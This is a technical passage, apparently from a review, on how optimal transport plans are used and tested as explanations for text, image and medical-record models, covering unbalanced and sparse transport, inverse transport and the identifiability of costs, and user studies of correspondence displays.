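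### Letting items stay unmatched

Partial transport doesn't require all the mass to be matched. The designer sets a total mass m, and the plan matches exactly that much at the lowest cost, without exceeding the mass of any item. With m = 2/3, the plan from F to G matches 1/3 from diabetes to diabetes and 1/3 from hypertension to hypertension, and leaves the fracture unmatched. The distance from F to G is 0, compared with 0.75 from F to H, so G is now nearer.

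The choice of m matters as much as the choice of ε. With m = 0.9, some mass has to go to the fracture again, and H is again nearer, at a distance of 1.10 compared with 1.93 for G. A distance of zero also no longer means that two records are the same, as the comparison of F and G shows.

Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed total with a penalty. The row and column sums may differ from the masses in the records, at a price that grows with the difference and with a weight τ. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If each record has a single item with mass 1, and t is the mass that the plan matches, the objective is

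Ct + 2τ (t log t − t + 1),

which is lowest at t = exp(−C/(2τ)). For diabetes and the wrist fracture, with a cost of 9, the matched mass is 0.22 at τ = 3 and 0.86 at τ = 30. The bad match becomes weaker but never quite disappears.

Wang and colleagues' distance is of this kind but uses a different formula for the costs. It puts "awful" at 2.04 from "happy" and 1.96 from the five-word text, which reverses the order. They also tested how well it identified good matches among 537 pairs of a short and a long document, which averaged 26 and 557 distinct words. The unbalanced distance was more precise than the word mover's distance at every level of recall. Using the new costs in ordinary transport gave a smaller improvement, so part of the gain came from relaxing the mass constraints.

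A nearest-neighbour classifier using this unbalanced distance made fewer errors than one using the word mover's distance on all eight document collections. On posts from 20 discussion groups, the error fell from 28.3% to 22.3%. The improvements were largest on collections where document length varies most. Relaxing the mass constraints therefore changes the model's predictions as well as its explanations, so a designer can't use an unbalanced plan to explain a classifier that uses balanced distances.

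Liu and colleagues keep the masses balanced but learn them. Their small model divides a query into 17 pieces on average, and the large one into 29. With equal masses, some pieces would have to match several others while some had almost nothing to match. The small model therefore learns to predict a mass for each of its pieces, so users have to interpret the masses too.

### Agreement with human alignments

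Arase and colleagues tested which kind of transport best matches how people align words. Annotators had marked which words correspond in pairs of English sentences and which have no counterpart, and the F1 score measures agreement on both. The embeddings came from the language model BERT, and all words had equal mass. The table gives F1 in per cent for links on which several annotators agreed.

| Method | MSR-RTE | Newsela | Edinburgh++ | Wiki |
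|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words without a counterpart | 63.8 | 33.3 | 27.4 | 8.3 |
| Balanced, exact | 20.6 | 41.4 | 49.0 | 66.5 |
| Balanced, entropic with threshold | 88.8 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 93.9 |
| Partial, exact | 89.0 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Partial, entropic with threshold | 92.2 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 93.9 |
| Unbalanced, entropic with threshold | 90.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 93.8 |

Exact balanced plans did worst on every data set, and by far the worst on MSR-RTE, where almost two thirds of the words have no counterpart. Their score was low even on Wiki, where few words lack a counterpart. Splitting a word's weight among several matches probably contributed, since two sentences of slightly different lengths can produce about twice as many matches as there are words in either sentence.

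Entropic regularisation raised the balanced score on MSR-RTE from 20.6 to 88.8, although entropic plans must also match every word. The difference comes from the last step, in which Arase and colleagues delete all entries below a threshold chosen to maximise the score on separate annotated sentences. A word with no good partner probably has its mass spread thinly over many words, so all its entries fall below the threshold, while a word with one clear partner keeps its match.

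After this deletion, the matrix is no longer the plan that produced the distance. Its rows and columns don't add up to the masses, and the deleted entries may account for much of the cost. The scores are evidence that the matches are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

The three kinds of transport had much more similar scores when the costs were learned from human alignments. Scores ranged from 94.6 to 94.8 on MSR-RTE and from 95.5 to 96.7 on Wiki. All three used entropic plans with a threshold.

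### Limiting the number of matches

Swanson and colleagues wanted plans short enough for a person to check. They consider even n + m − 1 matches too many, and control the number by adding two kinds of artificial item. A replica is a copy of an item, which lets that item have more than one match. A dummy can be matched to any other item at zero cost, so items that should stay unmatched go to it. All items, real and artificial, have equal mass, so the problem has a one-to-one solution, and the matches between real items are the explanation.

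Changing the number of replicas and dummies changes the matching rule. One version gives every item in the smaller record exactly k partners, another gives each item at most k, and a third requires exactly k matches in total. In the bronchitis example, requiring exactly one match pairs bronchitis with asthma at a cost of 2, the pair that the balanced plan avoided.

They trained models with these rules on four tasks. Two of the tasks were to find similar documents, one among technical questions from StackExchange and the other among news articles from MultiNews. For these, the items were sentences, and the models ranked documents by transport cost. The table shows the percentage of searches whose top result was correct and the average number of matches. The last two rows are models that use attention instead of transport.

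| Method | StackExchange, correct | Matches | MultiNews, correct | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport | 86.1 | 8 | 97.2 | 48 |
| One-to-one | 83.9 | 4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Exactly k (2 and 6) | 87.8 | 2 | 96.6 | 6 |
| Attention | 88.0 | 23 | 96.3 | 637 |
| Sparse attention | 88.3 | 19 | 97.1 | 330 |

On StackExchange, a model limited to two matches scored within half a point of the best model. On MultiNews, six matches did almost as well as hundreds. Because the designers built the limit on matches into the model before training, the matches shown are the ones that produce the score. This is an advantage over deleting small entries afterwards.

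The third task, e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here Swanson and colleagues hid everything except the matched words to test whether those words were sufficient for the prediction. The model with three matches had an accuracy of 81.3%. The attention model fell from 82.1% with all its weights to 76.3% when it could use only the larger ones, and sparse attention fell from 75.0% to 63.5%. But each word's vector in this task contains information from the rest of its sentence, so the matched vectors may be sufficient even when the matched words alone are not.

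The matched words agreed only moderately with those that human annotators had marked. The F1 score was 27.8 with two matches, 39.8 with three and 35.4 with four, although accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary attention scored 32.2. On the fourth task, which asks questions about a passage, the best transport model trained without human annotations scored 37.3, compared with 21.3 for attention. Eight people also rated 270 explanations from StackExchange. They found the transport explanations less repetitive and better overall, but the attention explanations more relevant.

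Swanson and colleagues chose k, the number of matches, for each data set by looking at the matches it produced. A user who sees two matched sentences can't conclude that the documents have two sentences in common, because with k set to 2 the model would show two matches whether the documents were near-duplicates or had nothing in common.

Another way to control sparsity is to replace the entropy with a quadratic penalty, which can produce exact zeros. In the bronchitis example, penalising half the sum of the squared entries gives p = 0.25 + 0.625/ε, up to the maximum of 0.5. The plan is identical to the exact one for every ε up to 2.5, and at ε = 5 it has p = 0.375. However, *Time Parameterized Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this penalty doesn't directly control how many entries are nonzero. The paper instead limits the number of nonzero entries in each row, and compares this limit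 to a depot having only three trucks a day.

*Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2022) limits the number of nonzero entries in each column of the plan and gives interpretability as one reason for wanting sparse plans. *Submodular Framework for Structured-Sparse Optimal Transport* (2024) builds sparse plans with a greedy algorithm and proves a limit on how far they can fall short of the best one. The main application in both papers, however, is assigning inputs to specialised parts of a neural network.

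A strict limit on matches can also conflict with the masses. If one record has two items of mass 1/2 and the other has three of mass 1/3, no plan can fill each column from a single row, because each row would then sum to a multiple of 1/3, not 1/2. The designer then has to allow more matches or let the plan depart from the masses.

### What to report with a plan

A caption for the entropic plan in the bronchitis example might read: "Balanced transport with Sinkhorn's algorithm, ε = 1, costs from 2 to 10, row and column sums correct to 0.001, no entries hidden." Readers can see from this one line that the settings could have caused the division of bronchitis between two diagnoses.

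The caption should give epsilon alongside the range of the costs after any rescaling. It should also name the solver, which matters most when there are ties, and for Sinkhorn's algorithm it should report how closely the row and column sums match the records. If items can stay unmatched, the caption should give the rule, its setting (such as m or τ), and how much mass each item has left over. If the display hides small entries or limits the number of matches, it should give the threshold or k and the shares of the mass and cost left out.

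When checking for ties, a range is more useful than a yes or no. Two linear programs can find the smallest and largest mass moved between any pair of items, among all plans that cost at most, say, 2% more than the optimum. In the bronchitis example with the original cost of 10, the mass from bronchitis to heart failure stays between 0.46 and 0.50. With a cost of 7.6, it can be anything from 0 to 0.50, although an exact solver would still return a single definite match.

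## What a plan cannot reveal about a learned cost

In many models the cost matrix is learned in training, and it determines which records count as close. A caption can report the solver, epsilon and the range of the costs but omit the matrix itself. People who see only plans have to infer the costs from the matches, and very different costs can produce the same matches.

A plan alone doesn't show whether two records are close. Suppose three records each have two items of mass 1/2 on a line. The first has items at 0 and 1, the second at 0.1 and 1.1, and the third at 10 and 11. With squared distances as costs, the optimal plan from the first record to either of the others pairs the lower item with the lower and the upper with the upper. The two plans are the same matrix, although the transport distances are 0.01 and 100.

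### Working backwards from matches to costs

Inverse optimal transport starts from an observed plan and looks for the costs that would make it optimal. Much of the early work was about people. In economic models of marriage, the observed couples form the plan, and the unknown is the surplus that each pairing creates, which acts as a negative cost. *Estimating matching affinity matrix under low-rank constraints* (Dupuy, Galichon and Sun, 2016) estimates this surplus from the couples to find the main factors that influence who marries whom.

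Stuart and Wolfram (2019), in *Inverse optimal transport*, treat migration between European countries as a noisy plan and estimate the cost of moving from one country to another. For 2002 to 2007, Germany reported 136,927 immigrants from Poland, while Poland reported only 14,417 people leaving for Germany. They call the problem ill-posed in general. If each ordered pair of countries has its own cost, there are more unknowns than equations with more than two countries. One of their remedies is to assign costs only to shared borders and add them up along the lowest-cost route. They also estimate how uncertain the costs are.

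Perfect data would not solve the problem. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) illustrates this with Gary Becker's model of marriage. Suppose every man and woman has a rank, and the highest-ranked man marries the highest-ranked woman, and so on down the list. Any surplus that makes a higher rank worth more with a higher-ranked partner produces these couples, so an infinite-dimensional family of surpluses fits the same data.

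When items lie on a line, the plan that preserves their order is optimal for every cost that is a strictly convex function of the displacement, as González-Sanz, Groppe and Munk (2024) note in *Nonlinear Inverse Optimal Transport*. Someone who sees only such plans can't tell whether the model squares its distances or raises them to the fourth power.

### Shifts that leave every plan unchanged

A short calculation shows how much freedom the costs have. Choose any number u_i for each item of the first record and any number v_j for each item of the second, and add u_i + v_j to the cost C_ij. For every admissible plan T, the new total is

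Σ_ij T_ij (C_ij + u_i + v_j) = Σ_ij T_ij C_ij + Σ_i a_i u_i + Σ_j b_j v_j,

because the rows of T sum to the masses a_i and the columns to the masses b_j. The last two sums don't depend on T. All admissible plans become dearer or cheaper by the same amount, so the same ones remain optimal. Entropic plans don't change either, since the entropy term doesn't contain the costs.

The table gives two sets of costs for the example with bronchitis and eczema. The second set, used in the earlier discussion of competing matches, adds 4 to the first set's costs for eczema and 3 to those for heart failure.

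| Pair | First costs | Second costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis–heart failure | 1 | 4 |
| Bronchitis–asthma | 2 | 2 |
| Eczema–heart failure | 3 | 10 |
| Eczema–asthma | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Transport distance | 1.25 | 4.75 |

Both sets of costs give a plan that matches bronchitis with heart failure and eczema with asthma. Heart failure is the closest partner for bronchitis under the first set, but asthma is closer under the second. A doctor cannot tell from the plan which of the two is the case.

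Squared distances between embeddings contain shifts by construction. If x_i and y_j are the embeddings of two items, then

‖x_i − y_j‖² = ‖x_i‖² + ‖y_j‖² − 2 x_i · y_j.

The first two terms are shifts, so the plan depends only on the dot products. Moving every item in one record by the same vector also adds only a shift to the dot products, so the records at 0.1 and at 10 had the same plan. *Supervised Word Mover's Distance* uses squared distances of this kind, computed after a learned linear map.

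### What plans, distances and potentials determine

A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the observations. *Identifiability and Exact Reconstruction of the Optimal Transport Cost on Finite Spaces* (González-Sanz, Groppe and Munk, 2026) shows when the cost matrix is identifiable from exact plans, transport distances and dual potentials, separately and in combination.

Because of the shifts, plans alone can determine the costs only up to u_i + v_j, and they usually determine much less. The costs that fit a single observed plan are those of the form

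C_ij = u_i + v_j + λ_ij,

where λ_ij is zero for pairs that carry mass and zero or more for all other pairs. This is the optimality rule again, with u and v as the potentials. For bronchitis and eczema, it reduces to one inequality: the costs of the two matches in the plan add up to no more than the costs of the other two pairs. For two records of 50 items, an exact plan with 99 nonzero entries gives 2,401 inequalities about 2,500 costs, but not a single equation.

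The equations a plan gives about the cost come from ties between optimal pairings. If an exact plan splits both bronchitis and eczema between heart failure and asthma, then both ways of pairing the codes must be optimal, so their total costs are equal. A plan in the middle of the set of optimal plans reveals all the ties. A plan at a vertex reveals none, and González-Sanz and colleagues point out that the simplex algorithm, a standard solver, always returns a vertex. Vertex plans are sparse, which makes them the easiest for people to read but also leaves the costs largely undetermined.

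The table summarises how further information narrows the costs.

| What an observer has | What it determines about the costs |
|---|---|
| Exact plans | Inequalities, with equations only for ties, and at best the costs up to shifts |
| Transport distances | Sometimes every cost, but checking this is practical only for small records |
| Exact plans and distances | Every cost, given enough independent plans |
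| Exact plans and the potentials of one record in each pair | The costs up to one constant per item of the other record, if the plans overlap enough |
| Exact plans, distances and all potentials | The cost of every pair that carries mass in at least one plan |

The second row may seem surprising, since a distance is a single number. In one of the paper's examples, which has two items on each side, four transport distances determine all four costs. But an observer who lacks the plans has to consider every combination of vertices that might have been optimal, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of items.

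House sales illustrate the fourth row. An analyst might know who bought which house and at what price, which gives the plan and one side of the potentials. The analyst can then learn about buyers' preferences between houses, but only up to a constant for each buyer.

The last row has a limit too. If no plan moves mass between two items, raising the cost between them doesn't change any plan, distance or potential. For instance, the plan and potentials between admissions A and B determine the costs from diabetes and hypertension to kidney disease, but give only a lower bound of 0.5 on the cost between diabetes and hypertension. If the costs form a metric, the triangle inequality adds an upper bound of 2.5.

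### Entropic plans contain more information

Every entry of an entropic plan is positive, and its size depends on the costs. The entries have the form

T_ij = r_i s_j exp(−C_ij/ε),

where r_i and s_j are the factors by which Sinkhorn's algorithm rescales the rows and columns. These factors cancel in a ratio of four entries, which leaves

C_ik + C_jl − C_il − C_jk = −ε log(T_ik T_jl / (T_il T_jk)).

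Chiu, Wang and Shafto (2021), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport*, prove that these ratios determine the costs up to shifts when ε is known and all entries are positive. At ε = 1, the plan for bronchitis and eczema has 0.389 on each of the two main matches and 0.111 on each of the other pairs. The formula gives −2.5, which equals both 4 + 5.5 − 2 − 10 and 1 + 1.5 − 2 − 3. An observer learns that the costs of the chosen pairing, before weighting by mass, add up to 2.5 less than those of the alternative. From the exact plan, the observer learns only that they add up to no more. An observer who doesn't know ε can't recover even the 2.5, because doubling ε and all the costs gives the same plan.

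This is one reason economists like the entropic version. In their marriage models, the entropy represents differences in taste that researchers can't observe, and *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains that this entropy makes the mapping from surplus to couples invertible.

A second entropic plan between records with the same items adds no information about the costs if ε is the same, but it can serve as a check. According to *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport* (2026), a single cost matrix can account exactly for several positive plans only if rescaling the rows and columns of one plan produces the others. Two displayed plans that fail this test can't both come from the same costs at the same ε.

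The information about the cost is often in entries too small to display. At ε = 0.1, the mass from bronchitis to asthma is about 0.0000019. A table with two decimals shows this as 0.00, and a program that deletes small entries removes it, so the reader again has only inequalities on the costs. Replacing the entropy with a quadratic penalty can have the same effect, since it produces exact zeros. *Well-Posedness and Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Optimal Transport with Bregman Regularization* (2025) shows that the costs are then no longer unique.

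### A metric can change without changing the plans

If all records draw on one list of codes, the ground distance from a code to itself is zero and the distance between two codes is the same in both directions. An arbitrary cost matrix need not have these properties, which rule out every nonzero shift. A zero diagonal requires v_i = −u_i, and symmetry then requires all the u_i to be equal, so no cost changes. González-Sanz and colleagues conclude that shifts are not a problem for symmetric costs with a zero diagonal.

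Another ambiguity takes its place. Let d be a metric and choose a number u_i ≥ 0 for each code. Define

d′(i, j) = d(i, j) + u_i + u_j for i ≠ j, and d′(i, i) = 0.

The number u_i is added to the cost of moving mass into or out of code i. It isn't added for mass that stays in place, so this isn't a shift in the earlier sense.

The new distance is still a metric. The triangle inequality holds because, for three different codes i, j and k, d′(i, j) + d′(j, k) is at least d(i, k) + u_i + 2u_j + u_k, which is at least d′(i, k). The other metric properties follow from the definition.

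Now take two records with masses a_i and b_i on the same list of codes. Under d′, a plan T has the total cost

Σ_ij T_ij d(i, j) + Σ_i u_i (a_i + b_i − 2T_ii),

because code i pays the surcharge on all its mass in either record except the part that stays in place. That part, T_ii, can't exceed the smaller of a_i and b_i, so the bracket is at least |a_i − b_i|. It equals |a_i − b_i| when all the shared mass stays in place. As an earlier section showed, some plan that is optimal under d does leave all of it in place. This plan reaches the lowest possible value of both sums at once. Hence the transport distance rises by exactly

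Σ_i u_i |a_i − b_i|,

and every plan that is optimal under d′ is also optimal under d.

Surcharges can affect the plan only by breaking ties. *Full characterization of optimal transport plans for concave costs* (2013) notes that with straight-line distances, shared mass may stay in place but doesn't have to. If every code has a positive surcharge, the shared mass has to stay.

A model can therefore add a weighted count of the differences between two records to its transport distance without this showing in the plans. If all the surcharges equal u, the added term is 2u times the mass that the records don't share. If u is large enough, the classifier ranks records almost entirely by their overlap. The plans would still show diabetes moving to kidney disease, which would wrongly suggest that the relationship between the two diseases made the records close.

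### The nearest neighbour changes and the plans don't

Admissions A, B and E show how this can determine a prediction. The masses of A and B differ by 0.4 for diabetes, 0.5 for kidney disease and 0.1 for hypertension. Those of A and E differ by 0.3 for diabetes and 0.3 for hypertension. The table shows the distances after different surcharges. The plans from A to B and from A to E are the same in every row.

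| Ground distance | A to B | A to E | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Surcharge of 1 on kidney disease | 1.05 | 0.60 | E |
| Surcharge of 1 on hypertension | 0.65 | 0.90 | B |
| Surcharge of 1 on all three codes | 1.55 | 1.20 | E |

With an extra cost on kidney disease alone, a one-neighbour classifier gives A the label of E instead of that of B. A user who compared both plans before and after the change would see the same matches.

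Training can produce the same effect. In the earlier example of a loss that pulls A towards E, 16 training steps changed the distances in the same way as a surcharge of 0.64 on kidney disease and one of −0.48 on hypertension. (Surcharges can be negative as long as the result is still a metric.) The nearest neighbour changed from B to E, but neither plan changed at any step.

The plan from A to B doesn't depend on the learned distances. Diabetes has 0.4 more mass in A than in B, hypertension has 0.1 more, and kidney disease is the only code with more mass in B. If the shared mass stays in place, the excess from the other two codes must all go to kidney disease. This plan is optimal under every metric on the three codes, including one that a model learned from random labels. The 0.4 that moves from diabetes to kidney disease follows from the masses alone, so it isn't evidence that the model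 has learned how the two are related.

Distances between codes affect the matches only when at least two codes lose mass and at least two others gain it. Delucchi, Kühne and Mühlherr (2024), in *Combinatorial invariants of finite metric spaces and the Wasserstein arrangement*, sort metrics into types according to which moves can occur together in an optimal plan. Excluding metrics with ties, they count 1 type for three items, 6 for four, 882 for five and 17,695,320 for six. With three codes, someone could inspect the plans between all possible records and learn nothing about the distances. Four codes can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. The six types correspond to the six possible orders of these three sums.

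The counts also show that plans between many long records can constrain the distances considerably, because surcharges are a small part of what could vary. A list of 56 codes, as in the hospital study described earlier, has 1,540 distances but only 56 surcharges. Delucchi and colleagues prove that adding surcharges is the only kind of change that leaves every comparison between sums of distances exactly the same. Other changes go undetected only until they reverse one of these comparisons. But a patient or doctor sees only a handful of plans, and the 56 surcharges that plans cannot reveal are enough to change a patient's nearest neighbours.

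Entropic plans don't hide surcharges as well, because they move some of the shared mass. If both records contain codes i and j, the ratio of four entries gives the distance directly:

d(i, j) = (ε/2) log(T_ii T_jj / (T_ij T_ji)).

For symmetric costs with a fixed diagonal, the 2025 paper on Bregman regularisation shows that the error in any recovered cost is at most 2ε times the largest error in the logarithm of an entry of the plan. At ε = 1, if every entry is correct to within 10%, the recovered costs are correct to within about 0.2.

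The formula doesn't help with A and B, though, because A has no kidney disease. Their entropic plan determines the distance from diabetes to hypertension, but for kidney disease it determines only that hypertension is 0.5 further from it than diabetes is. Adding the same amount to both of kidney disease's distances leaves the plan exactly the same, so the plan doesn't show the change of neighbour.

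### Publishing the costs

A hospital could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing more than the plans. For three codes, it would be enough to print the transport distance next to each plan. The plan from B to E moves 0.1 from kidney disease to diabetes and 0.4 from kidney disease to hypertension, at a distance of 0.70. If x is the distance from diabetes to hypertension, y from diabetes to kidney disease and z from hypertension to kidney disease, the three plans give

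- 0.4y + 0.1z = 0.55 for A and B,
- 0.3x = 0.60 for A and E,
- 0.1y + 0.4z = 0.70 for B and E.

The only solution is x = 2, y = 1 and z = 1.5, the original costs. After a surcharge of 1 on kidney disease, the printed distances would be 1.05, 0.60 and 1.20, and the same equations would give x = 2, y = 2 and z = 2.5. This is a small case of a theorem by González-Sanz and colleagues. They also prove that a least-squares fit recovers the costs from noisy distances, given enough sufficiently varied pairs.

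With 56 codes, an outsider would need at least 1,540 suitable pairs of records, so it is easier for the hospital to publish the cost matrix. If the model computes costs from embeddings, the embeddings and the learned linear map take up less space and also cover new items. Few doctors would read the cost matrix, but an auditor could use it to check whether a surprising match came from the costs or from the constraints.

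The dual potentials are useful alongside the costs because the potentials apply to a particular pair of records. In the plan from A to B, a surcharge of 1 on kidney disease raises that code's potential in B from 0 to 1, while the other potentials can stay the same. A user comparing two versions of the model would see the change in that potential even if the display omitted the costs.

### What the published costs leave open

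A cost matrix doesn't show how its numbers arose. They may reflect the disease labels, the starting point, or earlier plans, as in the hospital model that shortens the distances between codes it has already matched. To judge whether "diabetes is close to kidney disease" is a finding or an accident, a reader has to ask what another training run would have produced.

The loss in the example with A, B and E has many solutions, because it is zero whenever B is at least 0.35 further from A than E is. The table compares the costs after 16 training steps with the original costs plus a surcharge of 0.9 on kidney disease.

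| | After 16 steps | With the surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes–hypertension | 1.52 | 2 |
| Diabetes–kidney disease | 1.64 | 1.9 |
| Hypertension–kidney disease | 1.66 | 2.4 |
| A to B | 0.822 | 1.00 |
| A to E | 0.456 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of costs fit the training labels perfectly and give the same plans for the training records. But diabetes is closer to hypertension in the first set and closer to kidney disease in the second. For a new patient with only diabetes, the first model would choose a patient with only hypertension as the nearer neighbour, while the second would choose one with only kidney disease. Publishing either matrix would make that model's prediction clear, but it would not show that the other matrix fitted the data equally well.

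Real estimates can vary in this way too. *Learning Cost Functions for Optimal Transport* (2020) uses a Dutch household survey to infer which attributes of men and women go together in marriages. Its estimates depended on the random start of the clustering algorithm that first groups people, so the researchers ran the experiment 100 times and reported the average. An average is more stable than a single run, but readers also need the spread to know which values would stay about the same in another run. Researchers modelling hospital admissions could likewise retrain their model from several starting points and report how much each distance, and each patient's nearest neighbour, varies.

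Designers can also choose costs to produce a particular plan. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) considers a city that assigns students to schools and wants 60% of students with low social status to attend elite schools. One of the paper's methods learns costs for which the optimal plan comes close to such a target. A low cost between a student and a school may then reflect the target rather than the length of the journey, and someone who has only the cost matrix could easily mistake one for the other.

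Whether the data can determine the costs depends on what researchers can observe. *CloneOT* (Chen, Chen and Huang, 2026) predicts how individual cancer cells respond to a drug. Sequencing destroys the cells, so researchers observe different cells before and after treatment. If two equally common groups of cells exchanged their responses, the treated population would look the same, so no method could infer the right costs from the two populations alone. *CloneOT* also uses inherited genetic barcodes, which identify cells from before and after treatment that share an ancestor. It adjusts the costs so that keeping each family of cells together adds as little as possible to the total transport cost. In 14 sets of experiments, its predictions were more accurate than those of five other methods.

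Shifts in the cost don't affect the results in that application. They add the same amount to the total cost with and without the family constraint, and Chen and colleagues predict a cell's response from the plan, which shifts don't change. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the transport distance instead, so its predictions can depend on the part of the cost that the plans don't reveal.

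## Tests of whether plans explain predictions

An auditor who has the costs can check how a plan arose, but only an experiment can show whether the plan explains the model's prediction. Most papers that present plans as explanations offer a few pictures and a gain in accuracy as evidence. The main studies on images and text date from 2019 to 2024, so their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs still show what researchers did and did not test.

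### Matching patches of images

Image search systems usually turn each image into one vector and compare the vectors. The result is a similarity score, with no indication of which parts of the images are alike. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching*, instead divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and compute an entropic plan between the patches of two images. If S_ij is the similarity of two patches, the similarity of the images is

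Σ_ij T_ij S_ij.

A patch gets more mass if it resembles the other image as a whole, which keeps the mass of the background low. A patch's mass can therefore differ between comparisons.

To display a plan, Zhao and colleagues draw arrows between a few patches and print the mass and similarity of each match. They point out that the matched similarity is much higher than the similarity of the two average vectors. But when the cost is one minus the similarity, an exact plan makes the weighted similarity as high as the masses allow for any two images. The increase therefore helps tell species apart only if it is smaller for birds of different species, and their figure includes only pairs of the same species.

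The accuracy tests are more thorough. Zhao and colleagues added their method to 17 existing systems without retraining them. The task was to find another photo of the same class, using classes absent from training. The share of searches with a correct top result rose for every system, by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points for birds, 3.0 to 6.1 for cars and 0.1 to 2.1 for products sold online. The table shows, in per cent, what each part of the method added for one system.

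| How the system compares images | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vectors | 62.5 | 72.2 | 78.4 |
| Transport with equal masses | 63.6 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Both, with equal masses | 65.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Both, with masses based on similarity | 65.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |

Using transport alone lowered accuracy for products. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the plan having to match every part of a product, even when the other photo shows it from a different side. The best version adds the two similarities, so the plan accounts for only one of the two terms in the score. They did not test the arrows, for example by covering the highlighted patches and searching again.

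In *DeepFace-EMD*, Phan and Nguyen (2021) apply the same idea to identifying faces. Their system first finds the 100 faces whose overall vectors are closest to the new face's. It then re-ranks them by a score that weights the transport distance by 0.7 and the distance between the overall vectors by 0.3. To display a plan, Phan and Nguyen replace each patch of the new face with the patch of the retrieved face that receives the most mass from it, and darken the replacement if that mass is small. In one example, the system identifies Nelson Mandela even though a mask covers half of his face, because it finds photos with similar foreheads.

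Re-ranking raised the accuracy of one widely used face recognition network from 87.4% to 96.2% on cropped photos, but only from 98.5% to 98.6% on ordinary ones. When Phan and Nguyen re-ranked by transport alone, accuracy on ordinary photos fell to about 95%. On cropped photos, accuracy kept rising as they gave transport more weight. The plan therefore matters much more for some photos than for others, but the system can produce an equally convincing picture for all of them.

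Phan and Nguyen found a 4 × 4 grid easier for people to read but an 8 × 8 grid slightly more accurate, at 96.2% compared with 95.3% on cropped photos. They used the 8 × 8 grid for most of their accuracy tests but the 4 × 4 grid for the pictures in the main text. They did not test whether the pictures explain the identifications.

### A study with 709 people

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested such displays on users in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. One of their classifiers, EMD-Corr, finds the 50 training images closest to a new image and re-ranks them by a transport distance between patches. It then predicts the most common label among the top 20.

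This classifier's display is meant to be more complete than those of the earlier systems. The re-ranking score leaves out the distance between overall vectors, because including it would make it harder to see how much each patch contributes. The score uses only the five matches with the most mass, out of 2,401 possible pairs of patches, and the display shows all five as boxes on each training image. In early trials, nine or more matches made the display too crowded, and three gave users too little information.

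However, the display shows at most five training images, all with the predicted label, although 20 images vote. Users can't see the images that voted for other labels or the ones that the first step discarded.

The researchers recruited members of the public online, who had to pass a short qualifying test. Each person saw 30 images with the classifier's label and confidence, usually with an explanation, and decided whether each label was correct. Half the labels were correct, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects and animals, and from a collection of photos of 200 bird species. About 60 people took part for each combination of display and image collection. The table shows the percentage of their answers that were correct.

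| What people saw with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| Neighbours by overall vector | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| Neighbours by transport, without boxes | 77.7 | 64.1 |
| Neighbours by transport, with boxes | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Neighbours by a matching network, without boxes | 77.6 | 65.7 |
| Neighbours by a matching network, with boxes | 77.2 | 69.7 |

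Adding boxes to the transport neighbours raised accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 points on birds, but the 1.2-point gain on ImageNet was not significant. The benefit on birds did not require transport. Boxes from the matching network, which finds a counterpart for each patch without solving a transport problem, raised accuracy there by 4.0 points.

On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. This comparison is less clear because they were judging a different classifier, with different images and mistakes.

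For birds, transport boxes helped people reject wrong labels but also made them reject more correct ones. People who saw the boxes rejected about 50% of the wrong labels and accepted 85% of the correct ones, compared with 41% and 90% for people who saw no explanation. The extra suspicion improves accuracy when half of the labels are wrong, but the real classifiers were right about 85% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would be right about 80% of the time with the boxes and 83% without an explanation, whereas accepting every label would make them right 85% of the time.

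Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious when the boxes lay on the background instead of on the bird. If so, the boxes helped because they showed implausible matches, which is what a faithful display should do when a model relies on the background. But the study can't confirm this because it didn't test randomly placed boxes, which would also often fall on the background and might make people just as suspicious. The study therefore shows that boxes can be useful, but not whether they are faithful.

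Another experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. For the classifier with the matching network, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the automatically chosen patches with patches at five body parts that bird guides use, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, so the classifier did better with its own patches, which can include background, than with patches an expert might find more plausible. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the transport classifier.

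### Matching words with image regions

Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly supervised cross-domain alignment with optimal transport*, compute plans between the words of a caption and the regions of a photo. They give all words equal mass, and do the same for regions. They call the plan more interpretable than attention because it is sparse and its rows and columns have fixed sums.

Their evidence is a visual comparison of a plan with an "attention matrix". This matrix is the table of similarities between words and regions from which the model computes the plan, not the weights of a separate attention model. An exact solver can produce a sparse plan with the required row and column sums from any costs, including random ones. Sparsity and correct sums make a matrix easier to read, but they don't show that its matches are correct or that the model relied on them.

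Yuan and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. For each phrase in a caption, the model had to find the region the phrase refers to, although its training data did not link phrases to regions. A choice counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a box people had drawn. They used the same trained model to choose regions in two ways, by their entries in the plan and by their similarity to the phrase.

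| How the model chooses regions | Correct first choice | Correct region in top 5 | Correct region in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the plan | 36.0% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Similarities | 41.1% | 70.4% | 77.5% |

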